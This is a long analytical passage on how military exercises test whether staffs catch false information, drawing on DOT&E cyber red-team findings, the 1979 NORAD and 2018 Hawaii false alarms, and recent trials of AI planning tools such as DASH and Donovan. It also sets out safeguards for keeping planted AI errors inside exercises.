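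Planners write most of the MSEL in the planning stage. Specialists in intelligence, operations and supply turn each objective into a storyline, break the storyline into events, and write the injects through which the staff will learn of each event. A storyline can run for days and reach a dozen offices, whereas an airline event set involves two pilots for part of a flight. The MSEL manager merges the specialists' lists and looks for conflicts, such as a supply convoy that needs a bridge destroyed in the intelligence storyline.

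During preparation, the controllers load the list into a shared database and rehearse their parts. The exercise director, a senior officer outside the training audience, normally approves the list or delegates approval to the head of exercise control. Once the exercise is running, the MSEL manager or another senior controller releases, delays or cancels each approved inject depending on what the staff has done, and a role-player delivers the ones that are released. In the evaluation stage, the controllers and observers compare the staff's actions with the expected ones and discuss the main points with the staff.

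### Controllers, enemies and observers

Exercise controllers play nearly everyone the staff talks to. Some play the headquarters above it, and others play its subordinate units, neighbouring forces and local civilians. The opposing force, or red cell, decides the enemy's actions within limits the director sets. Observers sit with the staff, take notes and try not to give hints.

Corson and Kuemmerlein (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe the controllers' heavy workload. Both are US Army majors who help run a course for civil affairs soldiers, who deal with local populations and authorities. Controllers have to answer the staff's questions, decide the results of events, release injects and manage role-players while keeping up with the paperwork. The two majors write that many exercises are limited by manpower and time rather than by imagination.

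In a test of scrutiny, answering questions is probably the most delicate of these jobs. A staff officer who doubts a report will usually ask someone about it, probably a controller. A controller without an agreed answer may confirm the false report by mistake, or hesitate long enough to reveal that it is false.

Controllers write *pre-planned injects* before the exercise and *dynamic injects* while it is running. If the staff sends a drone to look at a bridge it has doubts about, for example, controllers have to quickly produce a picture that matches the ground truth and any earlier pictures. Hurried work is more likely to contain accidental errors, which the staff can't tell from planted ones.

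### A false report about a bridge

In the invented entry below, a staff receives false information before choosing a route for forty fuel trucks. The rows for the ground truth and the contradicting evidence are not part of the usual form, but they are useful when the message is false.

| Part of the entry | Constructed example |
|---|---|
| Time | Day 3, 09:00, unless the staff has already chosen a route |
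| Sender | A controller playing the engineer officer of an allied brigade |
| Recipient | The watch officer in the operations centre |
| Message | "Exercise message. Amber bridge standing at 06:00 and fit for heavy trucks." |
| Ground truth | The centre span fell into the river at 04:00 |
| Contradicting evidence | A drone picture taken at 06:00, in the intelligence folder since 07:30 |
| Expected action | Somebody compares the message with the picture, warns the convoy planners and asks for another look at the bridge |
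| Expected outcome | By noon, the staff marks the bridge as closed and sends the trucks by the northern road |

The message and the picture both describe the bridge at 06:00. If the picture were older, an officer could reasonably assume that engineers had since repaired the bridge. If it were newer, the bridge might have fallen after the allied engineer saw it. Because the times match, one of the two sources must be wrong.

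An officer catches the false report by opening the picture, seeing the span in the water and telling the convoy planners that the message can't be right. The officer doesn't have to work out whether the allied engineer lied or looked at the wrong bridge. Asking the brigade to confirm its report shows some doubt but isn't enough on its own, because the controller playing the engineer might repeat the claim and the officer might accept it.

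Timing also matters because once the watch officer marks the bridge as open on the shared map, the convoy planners see an ordinary symbol instead of a single unconfirmed message. They may never learn where the information came from. An analyst could also spot the conflict at 11:00 but fail to reach the planners before noon, so the staff would act on the error even though one person had detected it.

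The staff could also send the trucks north without checking anything. The planners might prefer the northern road because it has better cover from air attack. The watch officer might never read the message, so the map would still show the bridge as down, as it did that morning. A cautious commander might distrust all allied reports, including the true ones. In each case the trucks arrive safely, and a controller who checks only for the expected outcome would give the staff full marks.

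Observers therefore need to record who opened the picture, when, and what they told the planners. They should wait until the staff has decided before asking why it chose the northern road, since an earlier question would be a hint. The answers still need checking against computer logs or notes, because staff may misremember, like the pilots who "remembered" evidence of an engine fire. The controllers could send a true report about a second bridge to see whether the staff rejects good information too.

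Even a well-recorded inject yields only one result. An airline can give the same faulty clearance to fifty crews in a simulator, but few commands could repeat an exercise that costs millions of dollars. By the third day, two staffs that started from the same script would probably be in different situations anyway, for example because one had lost all its fuel trucks.

### Scripted theatre and its remedies

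Corson and Kuemmerlein complain that old designs and rigid control push exercises toward static "scripted theater". Their example is news articles and social media posts that controllers wrote in advance and that don't change with the trainees' decisions.

A fixed script can also encourage the bad habit of answering messages one at a time without asking what the enemy is trying to achieve, because a staff can do well if it gives the expected reply to each message. The staff then treats the false bridge report like any other message. A real enemy who wanted the trucks on that bridge might support the lie with a second report, or place an ambush on the northern road in case the lie failed.

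One remedy is to use computer combat models, which the Marine majors Yates and McDonough prefer to scripts. When they wrote, the Marine Corps' main model could represent up to ten sides, which could be friendly, neutral or hostile to one another. A lighter program ran on most laptops and could feed its results into the staff's own command software. With such a model, a staff that bombs a bridge or runs short of fuel faces the consequences even if nobody wrote an inject about them. Yates and McDonough still wanted people with real-world experience to check that the results were realistic.

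Calculating fuel and losses doesn't produce a clever enemy, however, so somebody has to direct the other side. Giving the opposing force more freedom to plan its own moves addresses the problem more directly, but it makes a planted error harder to keep intact. The enemy might capture the Amber bridge on the second day, or the staff might move its whole supply line elsewhere. The director could let both sides fight freely but keep them from changing the few facts on which a test depends. This is slightly artificial, though most of the staff would never notice.

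### Red teams in combatant-command exercises

Cyber red teams, who play enemy hackers, come closer than most role-players to planting false information at its source. They can break into a headquarters' networks and, in principle, change a record that every office relies on. Congress told DOT&E in fiscal year 2003 to evaluate information security at the commands and services every year, according to DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for fiscal year 2016. The yearly chapters show that commands seldom let red teams do what a capable enemy would do.

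Red teams sometimes altered data. DOT&E's *Information Assurance (IA) and Interoperability (IOP)* for 2011, which covers 23 exercise assessments, lists the opposing force's modification of friendly forces' operational data among the observed effects. DOT&E didn't say how often this happened or whether the staffs noticed. Two years later, the budget cuts known as sequestration reduced the number of planned assessments from sixteen to twelve. The 2013 report of the same title said that the commands had seldom permitted manipulated conditions.

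The next year was somewhat better, as "several exercises" included some data manipulation or attacks that cut off a service, according to DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* for 2014. But red teams mostly broke in and copied information, and exercise authorities usually stopped the opposing force from using what they had stolen. Under such limits, the enemy in the bridge scenario could steal the convoy's route but could not ambush the convoy. DOT&E warned that these limits could give a staff a false sense of security.

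The best public evidence on whether staffs notice problems introduced during an exercise comes from DOT&E's *Information Assurance and Interoperability* for 2012, based on 20 assessments. When red teams imitated more capable attackers, staffs frequently mistook the effects for maintenance problems, poor system performance or anomalies. Some thought they were artificial features of the exercise. Staffs then ignored significant events or failed to report them, so commanders and network defenders didn't know the state of their own network. Participants could use a set procedure to check whether a red team had caused a problem, but they found it slow and in several cases ignored it.

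It was reasonable to guess that a fault was ordinary. Operators named reliability as a problem in almost a third of the systems that DOT&E reviewed that year, so most faults probably had nothing to do with a red team. The mistake was to accept that guess without reporting or checking the fault. These findings cover cyber effects of all kinds, so they don't show how often a staff would catch a single false entry in a database that otherwise worked normally.

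Later figures on detection mostly concern network defenders. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* for 2015 found that defenders still detected few red-team activities during exercises. The 2017 edition reported that they had improved over three years and did much better when intruders had to use unauthorised software instead of tools already on the network. But finding an intruder is a different skill from noticing false information. A defender may find an intruder without knowing which records he changed, and a supply officer may notice an impossible fuel figure without suspecting an attack. The public chapters are also a poor source for a detection rate because DOT&E keeps many of the details in classified reports.

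Commands had practical reasons for the limits. Exercise authorities told DOT&E in 2015 that they feared cyber attacks would distract from their other training objectives, or even prevent the staff from achieving them. DOT&E observed in 2017 that a five-day exercise is barely long enough to confirm that a staff is ready for its basic missions. The red teams also worked on operational networks, where a mistake could do real damage.

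In February 2011, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered commands to include realistic cyber conditions in major exercises, but the order changed less than DOT&E had hoped. In 2012, a quarter of red-team activities directly disrupted networks, but no exercise suffered serious disruption. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* for 2018 lists 54 assessment events, 29 of which combined cyber operations with effects on a mission. These events included smaller ones spread over the year, so the figure isn't comparable with the earlier counts of exercises. DOT&E wrote in the same chapter that realistic demonstrations of fighting through an attack were still not routine. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* for 2019 repeated that most exercises and tests did not allow major effects, a problem DOT&E had reported for more than a decade.

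DOT&E also started to build separate networks where red teams could take actions that commands would not allow on live networks. The first, under development in 2013, reproduced the shared map display that a headquarters uses to follow a battle. Planners could use it to see how a false position would spread across the display and then script those effects into an exercise.

Money probably isn't the main obstacle, since in 2020 DOT&E put the usual cost of an assessment at $400,000 to $800,000, a small addition to the cost of a large exercise. DOT&E also reported that commands that routinely train under cyber attack are better at sustaining their critical missions, though this may be partly because well-prepared commands are more willing to invite an attack.

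Red teams that can imitate skilled attackers are harder to find. DOT&E supported 45 assessments during exercises in 2021, according to its *Cyber Assessment Program*. Breaking Defense (2022) reported that DOT&E was working with the Joint Staff to add realistic "cyber stresses" to major exercises, but that red teams were too stretched to imitate sophisticated attackers routinely. DOT&E described the same shortage in its 2022 findings. In 2023, it reported that many commands were making their exercises more realistic, and that Indo-Pacific Command was leading a move from training exercises to rehearsals of actual missions.

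Two of DOT&E's warnings apply to false advice. In 2016 it recommended procedures to verify who is taking part in a military chat room, which would also help a watch officer who receives a message about a bridge. In 2019 it examined Project IKE, a prototype meant to show leaders of US cyber forces the threats they face and help them develop courses of action. It warned that, without good security, an adversary might insert false reports into the leaders' displays.

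### Injects and headquarters from a language model

Corson and Kuemmerlein propose AI as a remedy for static scripts. For their course's final exercise, Operation Sluss-Tiller, a team of two used AI to help rewrite more than 2,000 pages of scenario material, moving the focus from counterinsurgency to large-scale combat. Corson and Kuemmerlein recommend giving a language model the orders, character histories, area studies and MSEL so that it can find conflicts. For example, a controller might ask which meetings on day four would no longer make sense after an assassination on day three.

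The model also writes injects during the exercise. It can draft an email from a fire chief, a hostile news article about an artillery strike or survey data for students to analyse. Because it can do this quickly, the scenario can respond to what the students did that morning. Corson and Kuemmerlein treat everything the model writes as a draft and have people decide whether to release it.

In Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026), Thad Weist, an instructor at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, describes a larger role for AI. For two weeks, 61 students acted as a division's staff while an AI system helped play the corps headquarters above them. The system's sources included Army doctrine, the corps order and the students' briefing slides. The only person in the control cell for that headquarters was a medical service officer with little experience in targeting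 or planning intelligence collection.

The system wrote enemy updates, reports on neighbouring divisions and assessments of the damage from strikes. In one case the simulation put a neighbouring division twelve hours behind schedule, and the system added two intelligence questions about a possible gap between the units. Its summaries averaged 20 pages, while such papers had rarely exceeded three in earlier years. Weist reports that the system helped a non-specialist produce high-quality guidance, but he doesn't describe a comparison with a human headquarters or a count of errors.

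He does warn that the model might invent plausible but false damage reports or forecasts, and that students short of time might accept them without question. The students also have good reason to trust the source, because a staff normally treats a report from its higher headquarters as authoritative.

Such errors would weaken control of the ground truth. When a controller plants the false bridge report, the controller knows it is false and an observer is watching for the response. An AI headquarters might instead wrongly report that an enemy rocket battery has been destroyed. If the opposing force keeps firing the battery, the students have received an unplanned wrong-advice inject, and the observers may not record whether anyone questioned it. If the controllers quietly remove the battery to fit the report, a student who correctly doubted the report will appear to have been wrong.

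Weist's team also fed the generated summaries back into the system as reference material. By the third day, the system was projecting the enemy's order of march and likely objectives five days ahead. Reusing the summaries helps keep a story consistent, but a fact invented on day one could then become a source for day three. A lone controller reading 20-page summaries on subjects outside his field would struggle to catch the error.

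The simplest safeguard is to keep the ground truth in a separate record that the model can read but only a named controller can change. The controller would check each generated inject against that record before release and mark any deliberate falsehoods. Having the same model do the checking is weaker protection, since it may misread the record the same way twice. With a reliable record, AI could make tests of scrutiny better and cheaper. Controllers could have it draft twenty versions of the bridge report, half of them true, and give each staff a version it could not have heard about from earlier participants.

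## When exercise data and real warnings were confused

A scripted false report, such as one about a bridge, does no harm as long as it stays inside the exercise. On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a Soviet missile attack appeared on the live warning displays of the North American air defence command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters, and the officers on duty did not know it was a test.

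### The NORAD false alarm

Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a set of White House memos, includes Defence Secretary Harold Brown's account to President Jimmy Carter. Brown timed each step from the first alert, without clock times, but PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the start shortly before 9 a.m. The three-minute and eight-minute entries below come from the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, and the rest come from Brown.

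| Time after the first warning | What happened |
|---|---|
| At once | NORAD's display showed a mass attack, with over 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain |
| Under 1 minute | Officials at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, saw signs that did not fit a real attack |
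| About 1 minute | Staff at NORAD began to notice inconsistencies too |
| 3 minutes | The test data stopped |
| Under 6 minutes | Officers at the command centres, by then in conference, judged the warning false |
| 8 minutes | NORAD assessed that no attack was under way |

The last two entries may measure different things, such as the officers' agreement and NORAD's formal statement.

The military had already started to react. According to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him aboard. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), a briefing for NATO allies, says the fighters turned back within minutes. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went to a higher alert.

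Some later versions are more dramatic. Robert Gates, a former White House official, wrote that an aide woke Carter's national security adviser at 3 a.m. with news of some 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. A 3 a.m. call doesn't fit an alarm that came shortly before 9 a.m., so it may have been about another false alarm, which began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980.

### Why the officers could tell

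The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. This was strong evidence that no attack was under way, as US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. The satellites sensed the heat of a burning rocket motor, while the radars tracked the missile itself, so a single natural cause was unlikely to cause errors in both.

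The satellites and one type of radar also sent their data straight to the main command posts, bypassing NORAD's computers. An officer at Strategic Air Command could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with the sensor data on another display and see that the two disagreed, without knowing what had gone wrong at NORAD. Data from the other sensors reached the command posts only through NORAD, so an error in its computers could have corrupted all of it at once.

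The alarm was an unplanned test of scrutiny, so it avoided a common weakness of exercises, in which participants expect a planted error. The officers passed, but they had a good second source and plenty of practice. Hart and Goldwater count 78 conferences held in 1979 to evaluate possible threats to North America, about one every five days, and another 1,544 routine conferences. Someone using an AI adviser that is right for weeks at a time would get much less practice in doubting it.

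Brown told Carter that the episode was reassuring overall. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured, because officers might have reacted more dangerously if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment or if relations had been in crisis. A second source is less useful as a check when it happens to show something that seems to confirm the error.

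Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack that followed stray data. Officers who had just dismissed a false warning might have been slow to believe a real one. The 1979 alarm provides no evidence on this, because it tested only whether they would reject false information.

### Test data escapes again

The cause of the failure is uncertain, although press reports blamed someone who had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds.

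After the alarm, Brown reported that nobody was now allowed to connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. The Air Force also got its separate test centre, which began work in September 1980. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, puts the cost at $16 million. The centre had its own equivalent of the warning computers, with no electrical connection to the live ones.

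Test data was mistaken for real data twice more in March 1980. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes a radar test on 5 March in which the computer treated a simulated target as real. The next day, during a test of the satellite system, an operator in Australia set a switch to the wrong position and sent out simulated data as real. This error was harder to detect by comparing NORAD's display with the satellite data, because the false data came from the satellite station. But the testers had given all participants 72 hours' notice, switched on warning lights at NORAD and kept an open voice line to every user, so everyone concerned knew about the problem at once.

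The false alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980 had a different cause, a faulty computer chip. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to test its lines to the other command posts. These had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Bomber crews started their engines, although NORAD had no sign of a launch. The duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the crews at any indication of an attack, so the alert doesn't show that the officer believed the warning. NORAD later replaced the filler with an ordinary communications test message. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should first compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data.

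A permanent unit now keeps simulated and live data apart. Smith reports in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality* that the unit configures systems for about 150 tests and exercises a year and keeps all participants on a voice call. According to Smith, none of the tests the unit has overseen since 1980 has caused simulated data to be mistaken for a real warning.

### 11 September 2001

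NORAD was running an exercise called Vigilant Guardian when hijackers seized four airliners in 2001. At 8:37:52 a.m., civilian air traffic controllers in Boston told the Northeast Air Defense Sector (NEADS), the NORAD unit for that region, that American Airlines Flight 11 had been hijacked. The person who answered asked, "Is this real-world or exercise?" The caller said it was not an exercise or a test, and NEADS ordered two fighters to battle stations.

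The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for the US government, found that the exercise had not slowed the response and had, if anything, helped, because more staff were on duty. A former member of the Commission's staff writes in *9-11*, a series of online essays, that the Northeast Air Defense Sector (NEADS) established within seconds that the call from Boston air traffic control was real. The exercise consisted of separate events, and *9-11* reports that none was running at NEADS when Boston called.

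Earlier delays were much longer. A Boston controller had known about the hijacking since about 8:25, roughly thirteen minutes before anyone reached the military. NEADS then had nine minutes until the aircraft hit the World Trade Center at 8:46. The hijackers had turned off the transponder, which identifies an aircraft to controllers, and NEADS did not know where to send its fighters. The fighters were airborne at 8:53.

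The question still shows how exercises can affect the response to a real warning. Someone who has spent days answering scripted emergencies has reason to wonder whether the next one is scripted too. Asking was sensible, and it worked because the controller knew the answer and had no role in the exercise. A staff may lose much more time if it silently decides that a warning is part of the exercise, as some US headquarters staffs decided about the effects of simulated cyber attacks.

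*9-11* also describes a simulated radar feed that was still on when the attacks began. At about 9:30, staff were told to turn off their "sim switches". The essays report no harm from the feed, but simulated aircraft on a radar screen could make it harder for an operator to find a hijacked one.

Later that morning, NEADS accepted a false report that had nothing to do with the exercise. At 9:21, Boston passed on word that American 11 was still flying and heading for Washington. The technician at NEADS asked several times whether this was right, and the caller repeated it. Two minutes later, NEADS ordered fighters into the air from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, partly to intercept American 11, which had crashed 37 minutes earlier. The Commission could not find the source of the mistake.

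The technician was right, by trainers' standards, to question whether the report was real, but could check only by asking the caller. In 1979, officers could compare the warning with satellite and radar data, which showed no missiles. In 2001, nobody at NEADS had a display that could rule out the report about American 11, and failing to find the plane on radar proved little once its transponder was off. At 9:34, NEADS asked a different control centre about the flight and learned by chance that another airliner, American 77, was missing. American 77 hit the Pentagon about four minutes later.

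### The Hawaii alert

On 13 January 2018, a drill at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency led to a false alert on phones and broadcasts across the state. The alert warned of an incoming ballistic missile, instructed people to take shelter at once, and ended with the words "This is not a drill."

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and telecommunications, investigated Hawaii's false missile alert. All Hawaii News' *Full report -- FCC preliminary findings on Hawaii false missile alert* (2018) reprints its first account. A night-shift supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency decided to test the day shift without notice as it came on duty. The supervisor phoned them, pretending to be US Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", as the agency's procedure required, but the middle came from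 the script for a real alert and included the sentence "This is not a drill."

Other officers who heard the recording understood that it was an exercise. The officer at the alert terminal reported hearing that it was not a drill, but not hearing the word "exercise". The Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* quotes the FCC's conclusion that this officer believed the threat was real, and that failing to hear or understand the instructions was the main human error. A misunderstanding between the two shift supervisors had also left the drill without enough supervision.

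Most of the people in the room understood that it was an exercise, but one person could send the alert alone. A news report reposted on RallyPoint quotes an FCC adviser as saying that staff sent real and test alerts from the same screen, choosing a prepared message from a menu. The software asked the officer to confirm, but an officer who thinks a missile is coming will naturally say yes. A second officer might have caught the mistake, and Hawaii later required a second person to confirm.

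According to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that its missile alert was false and 38 minutes to correct it through the alert systems. FCC official McGinnis told senators in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2018) that the delay made the panic worse.

The officer's response would have been correct if a missile had been on its way. The drill was meant to test whether the shift could act on a warning, but its contradictory wording turned it into a test of whether an officer could tell a drill from an attack. Hawaii also promised more notice before future drills, which makes confusion less likely but makes the drills less useful for testing how people react to a surprise. Disconnecting the alert terminal from the public system would have protected the public without giving the shift any notice.

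### Keeping false AI outputs inside a rehearsal

Suppose controllers want to give a headquarters staff a faulty AI plan that sends forty fuel trucks over a destroyed bridge. They have to hide the error, but they can tell the staff that the plan is part of an exercise. The safest rule is to mark every output as exercise material, sound or faulty, and keep the list of planted errors with exercise control. If only the faulty outputs were marked, the staff would soon learn what the mark meant. The controllers should also remove any statement that the plan is real, since one such sentence was enough to mislead the officer in Hawaii.

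Labelling exercise data is weak protection on its own, because an officer may copy a route into a message without its label. The AI system should also run as a separate copy that cannot write to live maps, send real messages or issue orders. This separation matters most for systems that act without waiting for a person. NORAD's computers automatically forwarded the false attack warning to three countries, and an AI agent with access to real email could send out an exercise convoy order in the same way.

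After the exercise, the controllers also have to remove the false material they planted. A false plan left in a shared folder could become a source for a real one months later, especially if an AI system searches old files for material. The controllers should record where each planted output went and have a correction ready in case one gets out. People outside the training audience who might receive such an output need advance notice and an open line to the controllers, as in the satellite test of March 1980. The staff being tested need not know which errors to expect, but everyone should know a phrase that means a report is real, and role-players may never use it.

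Isolating a copy of the AI system for the test also cuts it off from the live drone pictures and reports that an officer would use to check its plan. Those feeds can't stay connected, because a real picture of the bridge would show it standing and reveal the scenario. The controllers therefore have to build a second source that shows the collapsed span and that the AI system cannot alter. Without one, an officer who doubts the plan can only ask the system again, much as the NEADS technician could only ask Boston.

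## Staffs given AI plans in exercises, 2025–2026

On 18 July 2025, a team in a wargame at the US Army War College adopted an AI system's plan that did not account for the limits on the team's resources. The game centred on the Pacific, and its players were on a course for staff officers of theatre armies, the Army headquarters that each cover a large region. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report in *AI Command and Staff* that the team used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran the language model GPT-4o on a classified network.

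Because of earlier experiments, the organisers had discouraged the team from using AI at the outset, but the players turned to Donovan as soon as the rules allowed. Its plan looked valid, but about thirty minutes into play they realised they lacked the resources to carry it out. One player still answered, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, this deference delayed the changes the team needed and nearly lost it the game.

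Nobody had planted the flaw, so the organisers had no prepared record of who could have caught it, or when. The players eventually found it. More worryingly, one of them then treated the AI's approval as an answer to it. An observer who recorded only whether the team noticed the flaw would have missed that.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". People also tend to stick with the first plan proposed, whoever wrote it, and the article describes no team that received the same plan from a human colleague. Such a comparison would be easy to arrange by giving two teams the same bad plan, with Donovan's name on one copy and a human planner's on the other.

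In another exercise that month, students training as Army strategists used Donovan while drafting a US response to a Chinese cyber attack. Neither the students' proposals nor Donovan's responses mentioned Taiwan, which was also absent from the scenario and the students' papers. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot make the inferences that command requires in unprecedented situations. One omission by a 2024 model is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially as the students made the same omission. It does suggest that an adviser working from a staff's own papers may miss the same things as the staff, much as the language model in the Telluride flights made the same mistake about wing flaps as the pilots.

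Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think about a problem before they consult an AI system. They also want the Army to "break" models in training, so that planners see the failures for themselves.

### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has published more numbers. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. Software developers watch battle managers (who direct aircraft and weapons) and build AI tools for one part of the managers' work.

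In DASH-2, held in summer 2025, the task was to choose a weapon for a given target. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team running the series. By his account, the AI generated ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while the human operators took 16 minutes to produce three, but some of the AI's options were not viable. In one example he gave, the AI chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud and bad weather.

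In the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Reviewing 6,000 solutions at ten seconds each would take one person almost 17 hours, so an operator can examine only a few. If the software ranks the solutions, the ranking determines which ones the operator sees.

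Henley also reports that a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90, so more than two-thirds of that tool's invalid recommendations must have had the same cause. An operator who compares such a tool's options may find that they agree because they all contain the same mistake. But once someone has identified the mistake, it should be easy to catch every time.

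DASH-3, held in September 2025, required fuller plans. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy vessel. The table combines Claude's figures for DASH-2 with Henley's figures for DASH-3 in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

| Measure | AI tools | People |
|---|---|---|
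| DASH-2: time to generate options | About 8 seconds | 16 minutes |
| DASH-2: number of options | 10 | 3 |
| DASH-3: time to generate options | Under 1 minute | About 19 minutes |
| DASH-3: options viable and tactically valid | 97% (best tool) | 48% |

The organisers monitored the AI's output in DASH-3 and observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. However, even the best tool's options were not viable 3 per cent of the time.

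The comparison put the human operators at a disadvantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress and outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand. The operators often forgot or misremembered them, while the developers of the best tool had cleaned up all the data and rewritten the documents so that their software could use them. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

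### What the DASH scores leave out

The 97 per cent figure measures the quality of the tool's output. If an operator receives 100 options and three are bad, the tool scores 97 per cent whether the operator catches all three or none. To show how well operators scrutinise the options, the organisers would have to publish how often operators caught bad ones and how often they rejected good ones.

The operators' own score of 48 per cent also doesn't measure how well they would judge somebody else's plan, because recognising a bad plan can be easier than writing a good one, particularly with a one-hour deadline. But the airman who didn't know electronic warfare would probably have trouble with both.

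DASH-3 also provides little evidence of whether developers had fixed the kind of fault that Claude described. The simulation did not fully include weather, so human controllers introduced its effects, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed or that a flight was late. A tool could therefore do very well in DASH-3 without accounting for the way cloud interferes with an infrared weapon.

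The controllers' method could be used to test scrutiny of AI plans. If the controllers close an airfield after the AI proposes a plan that uses it, the operators have to notice that the plan no longer works. It is unclear from the published accounts whether anyone recorded this.

Operators reportedly came to trust the tools more. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, told the Air Force that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. That is a sensible reaction to a useful drafting tool if the user still looks for what the output lacks, but her increased trust doesn't show whether she did.

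### Later trials in 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force joined three kinds of tool in a larger experiment called MASH. The first recommended what to do about a target, the second ranked the weapons or other means for doing it, and the third added the supporting forces and timing. Each could come from a different company. If each tool were right 97 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right only about 91 per cent of the time. The final plan could look consistent even if the first tool was wrong about the target, because the later tools would have built on its output.

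According to Henley in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, the operators had instructions to stress-test the AI's decision logic and report its limitations. This was closer to testing scrutiny than the earlier trials were, although the operators were expecting faults. One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single task, and could do five or six in that time with the tool. No figure has been published for the errors the operators caught. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that the analysis was still under way and that early trends showed much faster decisions.

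Another DASH followed in July 2026. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed during play, and software that showed crews how each trial had gone. Henley reports that the tools freed up operators' mental resources, but gives no viability or detection rates. Ohlund said the programme was moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are realistic, but they make it harder to score how well operators scrutinise AI advice.

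### Student staffs working with AI

The US Army's Command and General Staff College compared two student teams doing mission analysis, the early step of planning in which a staff works out what its orders require, what it knows about the enemy and what could go wrong. A full staff of fourteen students worked mostly by hand. The other team, of two students, built AI agents on a Palantir platform and gave them the orders, Army doctrine and the commander's guidance.

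Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), by Thad Weist and Major Skyler Kepley, reports that a staff of students took about five hours and a team of AI agents two. The AI's briefing reached 60 per cent "equivalence" to the human one, or 90 per cent excluding slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents couldn't draw. The AI's problem and mission statements were clearer than the students', but its briefing lacked elements such as risk assessments, which Weist and Kepley attribute to the agents' instructions.

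Equivalence is a poor measure of correctness. A score of 100 per cent meant an exact match with the human products, so the AI would lose marks for correcting the students' mistakes. It would be more informative to compare both briefings with a list of errors and omissions that the instructors had prepared in advance.

The AI team spent one hour setting up the agents and one generating the products, with no separate time for checking. The two students may have checked as they went along, but a staff of fourteen has more people who might spot a bad assumption. The agent that compiled the briefing had access only to the other agents' output, not to the original scenario, so it could not have compared their claims with the orders.

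Weist and Kepley address the criticism that staffs may accept polished AI output uncritically and skip the arguments in which people discover unresolved problems. They say the risk is manageable if people validate the output, learn to instruct the AI properly and treat its work as they would any staff recommendation. This advice is reasonable, but the experiment didn't measure how well people follow it.

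A wargame at the same college on 12 November 2025 gives more evidence of people checking the AI's work. In Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, instructors and students describe how 32 officers in two groups used an AI agent to judge the results of each turn. Together, the groups completed nine turns in under three hours, while teams working by hand completed no more than two.

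After each turn, the officers met for 60 to 90 seconds to check the AI's output. They corrected loss estimates that were too optimistic, and made the enemy more lethal when the AI underestimated the enemy's missile salvoes. They could check the estimates against tables of the probability that a missile would destroy its target. In the sixth turn, the AI found a fuel shortfall that the officers planning supplies had missed.

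These corrections show that officers can catch unplanted AI errors quickly. The detection rate is unknown, because nobody knew how many errors the output contained. The output was typically 800 to 1,200 words plus tables, which would take three to five minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Some officers presumably read it before the huddle, since a turn lasted 15 to 25 minutes. Still, a group with 90 seconds for discussion is more likely to catch a loss figure that looks wrong than a plausible one that rests on a bad assumption.

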